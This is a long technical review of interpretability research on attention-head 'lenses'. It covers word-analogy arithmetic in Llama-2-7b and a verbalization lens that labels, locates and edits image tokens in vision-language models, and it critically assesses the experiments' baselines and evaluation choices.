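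Feucht and colleagues suspected that irrelevant information in the hidden states was interfering with the analogies. The hidden state for "Athens", like the one for "boat", represents much more than the word's meaning. It may even represent how the word sounds, since McLaughlin and colleagues (2025) found phonetic information in Llama 3.2. Subtracting one hidden state from another gives the difference in all of these properties, but only the difference in meaning is the same for every capital and its country.

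### A toy example

Suppose a hidden state had only three coordinates: a number for the nation, a 1 for capitals or a 0 for countries, and the alphabetical position of the word's first letter.

| Word | Nation | Capital | First letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athens | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Greece | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| China | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Beijing | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Athens − Greece + China equals (3, 1, −3). The Euclidean distance from this point is √20, or about 4.5, to Athens and 5 to Beijing. China and Greece are farther away, so the nearest word is Athens. The error comes from the third coordinate, which represents the first letter. Without it, the sum is (3, 1), which matches Beijing exactly. Feucht uses a similar picture in the slides, with a "semantic plane" and a "first letter axis" sticking out of it.

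A matrix can correct the answer by shrinking the third coordinate instead of removing it. If the matrix multiplies that coordinate by a factor $w$, the distance to Beijing becomes $5w$ and the distance to Athens becomes $\sqrt{4 + 16w^2}$, so Beijing is nearest for any $w$ below 2/3. A full-rank lens, which deletes no information, can therefore fix an analogy.

The wrong answer in this example, Athens, is one of the three words that went into the sum. These words, the operands, are strong competitors in any analogy. With Euclidean distance, the sum's distances to two of them are

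$$\|L(a-b+b') - La\| = \|L(b'-b)\|$$

$$\|L(a-b+b') - Lb'\| = \|L(a-b)\|$$

The sum Athens − Greece + China is as far from Athens as China is from Greece, and as far from China as Athens is from Greece. It gives the right answer only if it is closer to Beijing than to either Athens or China. This is harder if the lens puts the two words of a pair, such as Athens and Greece, close together, because even a small error can then leave the sum closer to China than to Beijing.

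### The experiment

Feucht and colleagues ran each word through Llama-2-7b and took the hidden state at its last token. They multiplied this by a matrix $L$ and calculated $La - Lb + Lb'$ for every possible combination of two pairs. An answer counted as correct if $La'$ was the nearest neighbour among all the words in the task. They repeated this at each layer with four versions of $L$:

- the identity matrix, which leaves the raw hidden state unchanged;
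- the concept lens, built from the top 80 concept heads;
- the token lens, built from the top 80 token heads;
- the sum of the OV matrices of all 1,024 heads.

The last version checks whether any broad combination of OV matrices would do as well as the selected heads. Feucht and colleagues took the number 80 from the earlier translation experiment, so they did not tune it for the analogies.

Every word in a task followed the same prefix. For capitals and countries this was "She travelled to", for currencies "You will have to pay in", and for most grammatical tasks "Here is a random word in English:". The prefix helps indicate the intended sense of the word. Without one, "real" is unlikely to be interpreted as Brazilian currency, and accuracy on currencies was much lower. But accuracy on common capitals and on nationality adjectives ("Brazil" and "Brazilian") was slightly higher without a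 prefix.

The prefix itself shouldn't create the parallelograms. If it adds the same vector to every hidden state, the sum and the target word's hidden state each contain one net copy of that vector, so it cancels in the distance between them.

The lists of possible answers were short. In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) counts 506 problems about common capitals in the word2vec test set, which is the number you get by combining each of 23 pairs with each of the other 22. The 23 pairs contain 46 words, so guessing randomly among them would be right about 2% of the time.

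### What each lens improved

On capital cities, the concept lens raised accuracy from 47% to 80%. It was also the most accurate of the four versions on family words (such as son − daughter + mom = dad). On present participles ("code" and "coding"), the token lens reached about 80%, compared with about 30% for raw hidden states.

These are the results for some of the word2vec tasks, with the number of pairs worked out from Linzen's counts:

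| Relation | Example | Pairs | What worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common capitals | Athens, Greece | 23 | Concept lens |
| Family words | uncle, aunt | 23 | Concept lens |
| Present participles | look, looking | 33 | Token lens |
| Plural nouns | cow, cows | 37 | Both lenses |
| Third-person verbs | search, searches | 30 | Token lens only |
| Adverbs | amazing, amazingly | 32 | Neither lens beat all heads |
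| Comparatives | big, bigger | 37 | Neither lens beat all heads |
| Superlatives | great, greatest | 34 | Neither lens beat all heads |

The concept lens works for plural nouns such as "cows" but not for verbs such as "searches". Spelling can't easily explain this, because the two words have much the same ending. The ending of "cows" changes the meaning by referring to more than one animal, while the ending of "searches" mainly makes the verb agree with its subject. We would expect this result if the concept lens brings out meaning and the token lens brings out written form.

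Adverbs, comparatives and superlatives (the tasks labelled gram1, gram3 and gram4) fit the pattern less well. Feucht and colleagues give "quick" and "quickly" as an example of a change the token lens handles well, but it did no better on adverbs than the sum of all heads. Comparatives and superlatives change both the spelling of an adjective and the degree it expresses, so a matrix that includes both kinds of head might have an advantage. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why plural nouns, which also change in both spelling and meaning, work with either lens.

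On capitals, the arithmetic was as accurate as Llama-2-7b prompted with five worked examples. Feucht and colleagues found it odd that the method was less effective on tasks that seem simpler, such as present participles. The errors were hard to interpret because the nearest neighbour was often one of the operands.

The distances in the toy example may explain this. For code − coding + dancing, the sum is as far from "dancing" as "code" is from "coding". If a verb and its participle have similar hidden states, "dancing" is close to the sum, and "dance" has to be even closer for the analogy to work. The concept lens may make this worse, since "code" and "coding" have almost the same meaning. The token lens could help by making the difference between the two forms larger relative to everything else. Feucht and colleagues don't report the lengths of the offsets, which would show whether this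 explanation is right.

### Relations that don't fit a parallelogram

Some relations can't form parallelograms whatever the lens does. Feucht and colleagues didn't expect good results for opposites, because the relation works in both directions. "Impossible" is the opposite of "possible", and "possible" is the opposite of "impossible". A single offset would need to satisfy

$$\text{possible} - \text{impossible} = \text{impossible} - \text{possible}$$

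and this holds only if the two words have the same vector.

The argument applies better to opposites in general than to the word2vec task, which consists of pairs like "likely" and "unlikely", always with the negative word second. Because the order is fixed, an offset for adding a negative prefix could work, just as one for adding "-ing" can, so low accuracy isn't inevitable. The argument is stronger for a separate antonym task with pairs such as "wish" and "regret", where neither word naturally comes first. It also applies to synonyms.

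Relations that link many words to one cause a different problem. Feucht and colleagues also tested 27 tasks from Todd and colleagues' research on function vectors, and one of these pairs words with their first letter. If "remember" and "rabbit" both go with R, a parallelogram requires

$$R - \text{remember} = R - \text{rabbit}$$

so "remember" and "rabbit" must have the same vector. That could be true only if the lens removed everything except the first letter. Feucht and colleagues list this task among the expected failures, yet they also report that the token lens is much more accurate than raw hidden states at identifying first letters. The two statements are compatible if raw hidden states do very badly.

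The reverse case, where one word has many possible answers, limits accuracy more directly. One task pairs US cities with their states, such as Tulsa with Oklahoma. The published formula subtracts a city's state from the city and adds another state, which should give a city in that other state. But Tulsa − Oklahoma + California is a single point, and at most one Californian city can be its nearest neighbour. Analogies whose expected answer is another Californian city count as errors. Currencies have the same problem, because many countries use the euro.

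Other failures may have less to do with geometry. One task pairs national parks with US states, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that such relations may be too complex for the model to encode directly in its hidden states. Failure on such a task is therefore only weak evidence that the concept lens doesn't bring out meaning.

### Reducing the lens to 256 directions

To find out how much of each full-rank lens the analogies require, Feucht and colleagues kept only its largest singular values and set the rest to zero. They varied the number they kept, using the best layer for each task. Accuracy held up with as few as 256 of the 4,096 directions but didn't improve, and Feucht says in the slides that low rank "isn't better".

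If the remaining directions had been adding a lot of interference, removing them should have helped. They were most likely already too weak to matter. In the toy example, a lens that shrinks the first-letter coordinate to a tenth of its size puts the sum 0.5 from Beijing and about 2 from Athens. Removing the coordinate altogether changes these distances to 0 and 2, and the answer stays the same.

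Feucht and colleagues conclude that their lenses in effect project hidden states onto a lower-dimensional subspace. This reasonably describes the matrices, but it isn't good evidence that meaning occupies a separate part of the hidden state. One reason is that accuracy also held up when they truncated the token lens and the sum of all heads, so working with 256 directions is not unique to concept heads.

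The tasks are also too small to require many directions. Any 46 hidden states lie in a flat space of at most 45 dimensions. Projecting them onto 256 random directions would change most distances between them by only a few per cent, apart from a common scale factor. Many analogies would still work, so accuracy with 256 directions can't show that the lens's directions are a particularly meaningful set.

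A better test would remove the 256 strongest directions and keep the other 3,840, rescaling the result if necessary. If the analogies still worked, the information they need would not be confined to the top directions. Repeating the truncation with thousands of words at once would also help, since different relations may depend on different directions.

### How hard the test is

The 80% accuracy is hard to compare with word2vec's lower scores because the two tests use different sets of candidate answers. In the usual word2vec test, the answer is chosen from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words or more. Mikolov and colleagues trained some of their vectors with a vocabulary of a million. In Feucht and colleagues' test, an answer such as "Beijing" is chosen only from the words in the task. That list of capitals and countries leaves out likely wrong answers such as "Shanghai" and "Chinese".

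Feucht and colleagues' test is harder in another respect, because it allows the operands as answers. Mikolov and colleagues excluded them, as did most later studies. In the toy example, excluding Athens would have made even the raw sum give the right answer. When Linzen tested word2vec vectors without this exclusion, the nearest word was the last one added (the equivalent of China) in 93% of cases and the equivalent of Athens in another 5%.

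Feucht and colleagues allow operands as answers, so under their rules Linzen's vectors could have scored at most about 2% across all relations. A shorter list of candidates wouldn't have helped, because an operand that beats the whole vocabulary also beats any smaller list that includes it. Llama-2-7b's 47% for raw hidden states is therefore better than it looks. (Linzen measured similarity by cosine, the angle between vectors, and Feucht and colleagues don't specify their measure in the paper.)

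The direction of the problem matters too. For capitals, Feucht and colleagues' formula starts from a country and looks for its capital, whereas the standard test goes from capital to country. Linzen found that reversing the standard problems reduced accuracy on common capitals from 90% to 53%. With Euclidean distance, the error between the sum and the right answer is equally long in both directions:

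$$(b-a+a')-b' = -\big[(a-b+b')-a'\big]$$

A large difference must then come from how close the competing words are. Running the lens in both directions would show how much of the 80% depends on that closeness.

Feucht and colleagues use the model's accuracy with five worked examples as a reference and describe it as the best performance the model could have on a task. Vector arithmetic could still score higher, because its answer comes from a few dozen candidate words, while the model's answer to a prompt can come from its whole vocabulary. Equal scores on capitals therefore don't mean that the lens has extracted all the information the model has about them.

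The 506 problems about common capitals are also far from independent, because they reuse the same 23 pairs. Each pair appears in 44 problems, half as the source of the offset and half as the target. If the headline figures come from this task, the difference between 47% and 80% is about 167 problems. Four pairs could account for 164 of those if every problem containing one of them failed with raw hidden states and succeeded with the lens. Results for each country, or confidence intervals based on resampling pairs instead of problems, would show whether the improvement is general.

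The main figures are for the best layer. Feucht and colleagues also use the best layer for raw hidden states, so the comparison is fair in that respect, and choosing among 32 layers is unlikely to create a gap of 33 percentage points. But someone using the lens on a new task has to choose a layer without knowing the answers, so the results by layer are a better guide to what they can expect.

### Comparisons that are missing

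The experiment doesn't include lenses made from 80 random heads. The sum of all 1,024 heads is a useful comparison, but it differs from the concept lens in both the number of heads and how the researchers chose them, and it includes all 80 concept heads. Random sets of 80 heads from the same layers would give a range of accuracies, and the concept lens should score well above that range.

The word-analogy test also lacks a comparison with a general clean-up of the raw hidden states, which could remove interference without using any attention heads. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that a few "rogue dimensions" with unusually large values or variation often dominated similarity measurements in four older transformers. When they removed three of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2's last layer and recalculated the similarity of many pairs of words, the new values explained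 only 23% of the variation in the old ones. The dominant dimensions were not the ones that mattered most for the model's predictions.

Standardizing each dimension, by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, largely solved the problem. Only the division affects analogies with Euclidean distance, because the subtracted average cancels in the same way as a shared prefix. Dividing stops a few highly variable dimensions from determining which word is nearest. If Llama-2-7b has such dimensions and the concept lens shrinks them, part of the lens's improvement could be unrelated to meaning.

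This is unlikely to be the full explanation. Both lenses contain 80 heads and come from the same formula, but one does better on capitals and the other on participles, whereas a general clean-up would probably help with both tasks. It is still unknown how much of the improvement from 47% to 80% comes from the choice of heads and how much would come from standardization alone.

A correct analogy can also come about in more than one way. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, separate the possibilities by breaking the similarity score into parts. With $o = a - b$ for the offset from the first pair and $o' = a' - b'$ for the other, and leaving out vector lengths, the score of the right answer is

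$$(b' + o)\cdot a' = b'\cdot a' + o\cdot o' + o\cdot b'$$

The first term measures how similar Beijing and China are, and the second measures whether the two offsets point the same way. The third doesn't depend on Beijing. In word2vec vectors, Fournier and colleagues found that the first term was usually much larger than the second, so a test meant to measure relations mostly measures how similar the related words are.

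Even parallel offsets may be weak evidence that the vectors encode which capital belongs to which country. If all capitals are in one region and all countries in another, the offset from any country to any capital points in roughly the same direction. Athens − Italy would then work almost as well as Athens − Greece. Adding Athens − Italy to China would move it towards the capitals, and Beijing might be the nearest one simply because its vector is similar to China's.

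Fournier and colleagues propose comparing the true pairs with shuffled ones. Their pairing consistency score is 1 if the offsets of true pairs are always more similar to each other than those of shuffled pairs, and 0.5 if there is no difference. By this measure, several popular sets of word vectors did represent relations, although the standard test was a poor way to show it. Feucht and colleagues don't report such a comparison for the lenses.

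This matters more for the claim about parallelograms than for the one about the concept lens. A lens that separates capitals from countries while keeping each capital near its own country still brings out meaning, but that doesn't show that the model has a single direction for "capital of".

### Other models

Feucht and colleagues ran the experiment only on Llama-2-7b, and their published code covers only that model. Nobody appears to have repeated it on another model. That would require a ranking of that model's heads, and such rankings already exist for the three other models in the research on concept induction.

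Evidence on newer models is mixed and comes from raw hidden states. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate how similar the two relations in each analogy were, then tested how well parallel offsets predicted the ratings. The regression coefficient was 0.193 with GloVe vectors, 0.094 with hidden states from Gemma-3-27B, and 0.033 to 0.041 with those from two Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V3.1. Putting the words in the context of the full analogy made the predictions even weaker. Liu and colleagues conclude there is little evidence that the models represent parallelograms internally.

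This doesn't contradict the result for the concept lens. Feucht and colleagues also found that raw hidden states worked only moderately well, which they attribute to other information hiding the parallelograms. The analogies that Liu and colleagues used are also less clear-cut than analogies about capitals. For example, the models' top answer to "beggar is to poverty as child is to" was "innocence". Applying a concept lens to the same hidden states would show whether it makes their offsets predict human ratings better.

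Liu and colleagues also trained a single transformation of the GloVe vectors to make analogies fit parallelograms better. With it, the arithmetic ranked 9.8% of human answers first among about 2.2 million words, up from 4.8%. A similar transformation trained on Llama-2-7b's hidden states would be a useful comparison for the concept lens, which has had no training on analogies. If it did only slightly better than the lens on new word pairs, the concept heads would already provide most of the benefit that a linear map can.

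The idea that language models use vector arithmetic predates the lens. In 2023, Merullo and colleagues pointed out that the relation vectors in GPT2-Medium, such as the one for "get the capital", work much like offsets in word2vec. Their result describes what the model computes as it runs, whereas Feucht and colleagues do their arithmetic outside the model.

Feucht and colleagues speculate that these relation vectors may be the same as the offset Athens − Greece after the concept lens is applied to it. The two experiments used different models, so the idea needs testing within one of them. A researcher could calculate the transformed offset in Llama-2-7b and add it to the hidden state for "Poland" in a late layer. The test would be whether this makes "Warsaw" more likely than adding an offset of the same length from mismatched pairs does.

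## An OV lens for image tokens

Photographs allow a more direct test of readouts than word analogies do, because annotators have already labeled the objects in many photographs and their locations. In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht and colleagues build an OV lens for models that take both images and text, and compare its output with such annotations. They study four open models: Qwen3-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-8B from Alibaba, Molmo2-7B from the Allen Institute for AI, and the much larger Llava-Next-34B.

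The discovery was partly an accident. Feucht was studying optical character recognition (OCR), which converts pictures of text into text, and applied a sum of OV matrices to a test picture containing the word "Hey" and an emoji. This gave "Hey" at the word's position, as expected, and "emoji" at the emoji's position, where Feucht had expected noise.

### How an image becomes hidden states

A vision-language model is a language model with a second network, the vision encoder, in front of it. The encoder divides the image into small square patches and computes a vector for each. A third network, the connector, converts these vectors to the dimension of the language model's hidden states. They enter the residual stream as image tokens, in the same sequence as the prompt tokens. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) trained only the connector, on image captions, and left the encoder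 and the language model unchanged. The resulting models' captions scored 6.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.5 for Qwen2-VL-7B, a finished model.

Image tokens have no entry in the vocabulary, so their hidden state at layer 0 is the connector's output rather than a word embedding. If a lens finds the right word there, the information must have come from the encoder and connector, because the language model has not computed anything yet. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) points out that image tokens also can't attend to a question that comes after them, so their hidden states depend only on the image.

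Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) describes how its Qwen3-VL models use a connector to merge each 2 × 2 block of encoder vectors into one image token. Further connectors take vectors from three earlier stages of the encoder and add them to the hidden states of the language model's first three layers, so a readout at layer 0 does not include these additions.

The later additions may not matter much for naming what a picture shows. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) gave the input and the later additions two versions of the same photograph, with one object in different colours, and asked for the object's colour. In Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B, changing the input alone changed 65–74% of the answers, while changing the later additions alone changed none. Degrading the input image gave the additions more influence, so they do carry usable information.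 But for a clear photograph, the answer follows the colour present at layer 0.

### Heads that transcribe printed words

To find heads for the lens, Feucht and colleagues printed random single-token English words in large type over photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. The prompt asked the model to transcribe the word and began the answer with "Word:". The four models got 80–93% of the words right. On plain white backgrounds, accuracy fell to 7% for Qwen3-VL-2B and 5% for Qwen3-VL-8B, which is strange because Qwen trained these models on millions of documents. The head rankings are therefore based on a slightly unusual reading task.

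At the last position of the prompt, where the model is about to write the word, they decoded each head's output separately with the logit lens. A head's OCR score is the average probability of the printed word $w_x$ over a set $X$ of images:

$$\text{OCR}(l,h) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_x^{(l,h)})\big)[w_x]$$

Here $h_x^{(l,h)}$ is the vector that head $h$ in layer $l$ writes to the residual stream for image $x$.

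Unlike the concept copying score, this score doesn't measure whether the head affects the model's answer. Even a head that writes a tiny vector towards "bike" can score highly because of the final normalization. Feucht and colleagues therefore needed ablation to show that the heads matter. When they mean-ablated the top 10% of heads (45 of 448 in Qwen3-VL-2B and 115 of 1,152 in Qwen3-VL-8B), transcription failed completely in all four models. High-scoring heads cluster in late layers, so the researchers also ablated equal numbers of random late-layer heads, which did less damage.

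In *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025) had already identified OCR heads and found that many heads take part in extracting text from images, unlike the sparse retrieval heads known from text. The late position of the heads in all four of Feucht and colleagues' models is more surprising, since the models connect their encoders to the language model in different ways. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) gives such differences as a reason that text from images might take different routes.

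### The same heads on things without text

Feucht and colleagues call these components verbalization heads because they don't only process text. In a frame from a cartoon, the two top-scoring heads of Qwen3-VL-2B attend to the subtitle "[steamboat sound]" when the prompt asks for a transcription. They attend to the mouse when the prompt asks which animal is in the picture, and to a lifebelt when it asks for the lifebelt's colour. Six of the eleven "filter heads" in the text-only model underneath, which pick out the item in a list that fits a request, are also verbalization heads. (Gaze heads overlap with them too, at about three times the rate expected by chance.)

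Attention alone doesn't show what a head writes. The experiment with the bird's wing and "feathers" tested what the heads write. When the researchers redirected the same heads to a branch, Qwen3-VL-8B answered "branch". These are individual examples from one picture.

The evidence that models rely on these heads for ordinary questions is modest. When Feucht and colleagues removed the top OCR heads from Qwen3-VL-2B, it answered yes-or-no and counting questions about images as well as before. Accuracy on other questions, such as what type of food a picture shows, fell slightly more than when they removed random heads. This fits the idea that the heads help name things, but suggests the model has other ways of doing so.

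Selecting heads by OCR score also biases the lens toward readable output, as logit-contribution scoring would. The score favors heads whose output decodes to words under the logit lens, and the verbalization lens decodes their sum with the same unembedding. The lens will therefore tend to return words for any hidden state, so readability alone is weak evidence of what an image token contains. The same would be true of a lens made with Head Pursuit, a method described in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) that scores heads by how well their outputs fit unembedding directions.

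The head selection can't easily produce correct labels for the photographs. The researchers scored heads only on printed words, which were chosen at random and unrelated to the photographs behind them, so returning "cloud" for a patch of clouds did not raise a head's score. The useful tests of the lens therefore check its labels against the picture.

### Readable labels from layer 0

One of the published examples is a street scene with a sign. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the verbalization lens returns "pathway" for a patch containing that printed word and "cloud" for a patch of sky. The raw logit lens returns mostly noise for these tokens until the later layers. For Molmo2-7B, the raw logit lens at layer 0 gives fragments such as "inski", "ibraltar" and "APSHOT" for the same photograph. The verbalization lens instead gives "yellow", "diamond", "sign", "grass" or "concrete" at many positions. Its output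 still contains some nonsense, such as "ysz" and "fty", and words with no clear connection to the scene, such as "meal".

Other researchers had also found early layers unreadable with the raw logit lens. In an example from *Encoded but Unused*, the image tokens for a plate decode to "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers onward. In Qwen3-VL-8B and Molmo2-7B, however, the verbalization lens finds suitable words at layer 0 by applying a fixed matrix, so the information must already be there in a linear form. The raw logit lens misses it because it projects onto the wrong directions. This counts against one interpretation of the earlier results, that image and text representations become aligned only in the middle layers.

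In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion without using attention heads or the unembedding. They took the vector for a word such as "Jupiter" at one layer of Gemma 3 4B and adjusted the pixels of a grey image until its hidden states pointed in the same direction. They then asked GPT-5 what the image showed. When the question named the category, GPT-5 recognized more than half of the animals and activities and about 70% of the seasons at layer 1. Without this hint, it reliably recognized only animals. Wybitul and colleagues note that a failure could come from the image-making process, so these figures are a lower bound on alignment.

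It is still surprising that heads from late layers can read a hidden state at layer 0, but results from Krojer and colleagues may partly explain it. They compared image tokens with hidden states from text at various layers, and found that image tokens at the input were usually most similar to text from the middle of the model, often layer 8 or 16. Image tokens also changed little across layers. An image token may thus enter the model already resembling partly processed text, which would make it closer to the hidden states that the verbalization heads normally read. They found this pattern in Llava-Next-34B, but did not test the Qwen3-VL models or Molmo2.

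### Detecting objects

Feucht and colleagues ran a quantitative test on COCO, a dataset of images annotated with everyday objects. They followed *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations* (Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues, 2024), which had applied the raw logit lens to image tokens in two older models. For each object with a single-token name, such as "backpack", they sampled 512 images that contained it and 512 that didn't (128 of each for Llava-Next-34B). They decoded every image token at a given layer and scored each image by the highest probability of the object's name across its tokens.

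Across the layers, the verbalization lens gave much higher probabilities to objects that were present than to absent ones. The gap under the raw logit lens was small until late layers, and a lens made from all of a model's heads also produced a smaller gap than the verbalization lens. The verbalization lens's gap resolves the simplest version of the selection problem, because a matrix that wrote "backpack" regardless of its input would give the same score to images with and without a backpack.

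The verbalization lens's advantage looks smaller when measured by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with the object scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The verbalization lens comes close to 1 at all layers, but the lens made from all heads can also reach high values, and the raw logit lens does better in the Qwen models than you would expect from its small probability gaps. These two methods often rank the images correctly even though they give the right word only a tiny probability.

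The information that separates the two sets of images is therefore also available through heads other than the verbalization heads. Selecting the verbalization heads mainly makes the right word more probable, as expected from a score that is higher for heads that write along the unembedding's rows. This helps an analyst who doesn't know what to look for, because they see only the top of the list, but it is weaker evidence that these heads read something other heads don't.

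The test also doesn't require the lens to find the object itself. The comparison images were random, so a kitchen scene could raise the probability of "oven" whether or not an oven was visible. Comparing kitchens with and without ovens would be a harder test.

### Locating objects

If the lens responds to individual objects and not just to the scene, an object's name should be most probable at the tokens that show it. In one photograph, "orange" is most probable at the token containing a small orange, although its probability there is only 0.05. Another photograph shows a mobile phone and a landline. In Qwen3-VL-2B, "phone" picks out both. The Chinese word 手机 (mobile phone) picks out only the mobile, and 电话, which usually means a landline, picks out only the landline.

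Feucht and colleagues measured this on 512 COCO images, which contained 1,216 combinations of an image and an object category. They took each token's highest probability across all layers and marked the token if it exceeded a threshold, which they had chosen on 128 other images. Intersection over union (IoU) compares the marked tokens $M$ with the tokens $T$ that really contain the object:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap T|}{|M \cup T|}$$

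The mIoU is the mean over all combinations. Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well the probabilities rank the object's tokens above the rest, and does not depend on a single threshold. As a baseline, Feucht and colleagues built a lens from a random 10% of the heads.

| Model and measure | Verbalization lens | Raw logit lens | Lens from random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, mIoU | 0.190 | 0.161 | 0.167 |
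| Qwen3-VL-8B, mAP | 0.407 | 0.374 | 0.302 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, mIoU | 0.249 | 0.223 | 0.157 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, mAP | 0.463 | 0.462 | 0.224 |

The verbalization lens has the highest score in every row, but some margins are very small. On Qwen3-VL-2B, its mAP is practically the same as that of the raw logit lens.

The mIoU figures look even weaker when compared with a trivial method that marks every image token as the object. On average, 15.7% of the tokens contain the object, so this method would score about 0.157, since $M \cap T$ would be $T$ and $M \cup T$ would be the whole image. The random-head lens also scores 0.157 on Qwen3-VL-2B. Its threshold is about $5 \times 10^{-8}$, so it may well be marking nearly every token. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the raw logit lens and random heads score barely above 0.157, and the verbalization lens exceeds it by about 0.03. The mAP figures are more encouraging, because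 every method clearly beats the roughly 0.157 that a random ranking would score.

Feucht and colleagues suggest that the scores are low partly because of register tokens, image tokens in which the encoder stores information about the whole picture. In the street scene, one such token decodes to "outdoors". A lens could decode this token correctly and still score poorly on location. Taking the maximum over layers also helps the raw logit lens, which works best in late layers, and hides the verbalization lens's advantage in early layers. Scores for layer 0 alone would test that advantage directly.

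The random-head baseline shows that summing a random 10% of the heads is not enough, so the selection of heads matters. However, Feucht and colleagues report this baseline only for localization on the two Qwen models. They also don't restrict the random heads to late layers, although they did for the ablations. Late heads are more likely to write vectors that the unembedding can decode, so the verbalization lens could outperform the baseline partly because its heads are late. Testing a lens made from random late heads on both detection and localization would show how much the OCR score itself contributes.

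### A comparison with LatentLens

LatentLens provides a different check because it doesn't use selected heads or the unembedding. Krojer and colleagues ran about three million short image descriptions through a language model as text and stored samples of the hidden states at several layers. To label an image token, LatentLens finds the stored hidden states with the highest cosine similarity to the token's hidden state and returns the words they came from, in context. A patch from a church tower might match "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

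GPT-5 judged each method's top five words for a patch, using the image with a box drawn around the patch and its neighbours. The patch counted as interpretable if at least one word described something visible in the box, a related idea, or something elsewhere in the picture. Averaged over 15 models, 68% of image tokens were interpretable with LatentLens and 24% with the raw logit lens. GPT-5's judgements agreed substantially with people's on 1,020 examples (Cohen's κ of 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

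Feucht and colleagues ran the same test on their four models, with one patch from each of 100 COCO images at six layers. On Llava-Next-34B, the verbalization lens scored 40.5 percentage points higher than LatentLens on average across layers. On the other three models, the two methods were about equal. The large gain reflects LatentLens's weakness on Llava-Next-34B as much as the new lens's strength. Krojer and colleagues had already reported that LatentLens averaged only 33–35% on this model and another large one, and in the new comparison LatentLens's scores dip in the early and middle layers.

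The near-equality on the other models is more informative about the selection problem. LatentLens uses no heads, yet it finds language-like content in early image tokens about as often as the lens made from word-writing heads. This makes it less likely that the heads create that content. Benno Krojer co-wrote both papers, so the comparison is not independent, but he had no reason to set up LatentLens badly.

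The test is lenient, though. A word passes even if it fits the scene but not the patch, so "outdoors" would pass for almost any patch of a landscape. The scores also don't show whether the two methods return the same words. The verbalization lens needs only the model's weights, while LatentLens needs a stored index of about 26 GB, or 250 MB with a 1% sample that works nearly as well. But LatentLens can give whole words and sentences instead of single tokens.

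### Editing an image through the inverse

A correct label shows that a hidden state contains some information, but the model might not use that information. Feucht and colleagues therefore used the lens in reverse to change what a model describes. They tried to replace one object with another in the model's description by editing the hidden states of the image tokens, without changing the image.

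Let $u_c$ be the unembedding's row for the name of an object $c$, such as "ant". The lens maps hidden states towards such rows, so its inverse should give a vector in the coordinates of the hidden states that stands for the object:

$$v_c = L^{-1}u_c$$

By construction, $Lv_c = u_c$. Adding $v_c$ to a hidden state moves the output of the lens exactly along the row for "ant".

The full inverse causes trouble because *L* has many small singular values. Consider an invented lens with two dimensions, which multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1. For $u_c = (1, 1)$, the inverse gives $v_c = (0.1, 10)$. Almost all of this vector lies along the coordinate that the lens barely reads, so an edit would mostly change something irrelevant. Feucht and colleagues avoid this with a pseudo-inverse, which keeps only the *k* largest singular values:

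$$v_c = \sum_{r=1}^{k} \frac{p_r \cdot u_c}{\sigma_r}\,q_r$$

With $k = 1$, the example gives $(0.1, 0)$, without the unwanted part. In a trial on 100 images, edits with the full inverse had no effect. Feucht and colleagues chose a *k* that accounts for 60% of the sum of the squared singular values.

(The transpose would be another way to get a direction from the lens. $L^{\top}u_c$ is the direction that determines how strongly the lens scores a token, as with the readouts on text, whereas the inverse gives the vector that produces a chosen output. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) uses the transpose of a different lens for edits in vision-language models.)

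The edit has three steps. For each hidden state *a* at an image token, the researchers first measure how much of the unwanted object it contains:

$$\lambda = \frac{a \cdot v_{rem}}{\|v_{rem}\|^2}$$

They subtract that amount and add the new object in proportion:

$$a^{*} = a - \lambda\,v_{rem} + \alpha\lambda\,v_{add}$$

If λ is 2 and α is 4, the edit removes two units of "ant" and adds eight units of "iPod". The same operation runs at every image token and every layer. At tokens with no ant, λ should be near zero and the edit should do almost nothing, so nobody has to mark where the object is. This assumes that little else in a hidden state lies along $v_{rem}$, which the formula doesn't guarantee.

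Repeating the edit at every layer can make it stronger than α alone would make it. After one edit, any remaining component along $v_{rem}$ comes from the vector just added. Suppose the two vectors have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.2, and ignore what the next layer writes. Each λ is then 0.8 times the previous one if α is 4, so the edits shrink, but twice the previous one if α is 10, so they grow. Feucht and colleagues found that an α of 10 damaged unrelated parts of the captions, and this build-up may be one reason.

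### What the edits changed

Feucht and colleagues tested the edit on 256 ImageNet photographs, each with a randomly chosen replacement for its main subject. The models described the edited image, and another language model, o4-mini, rated the captions from 0 to 10 on how prominent the old and new objects were, how well the rest of the description matched the original caption, and how coherent the writing was. Edits with lens vectors worked better than the same edits with raw unembedding rows and did not heavily damage the rest of the caption. They worked best with α above 1, and Qwen3-VL-8B needed a larger α than Qwen3-VL-2B. The results are average ratings, so they don't show how often the replacement succeeded.

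In one of those examples, Qwen3-VL-2B described an ant on a plant stem as an iPod with a "glossy, reddish-brown finish", keeping the ant's colour. After an edit from "tractor" to "revolver", Qwen3-VL-8B described a surreal revolver modified to look like a classic car, apparently to account for the wheels, licence plate and driver. The edit thus changes the object's identity but leaves much of its appearance in place.

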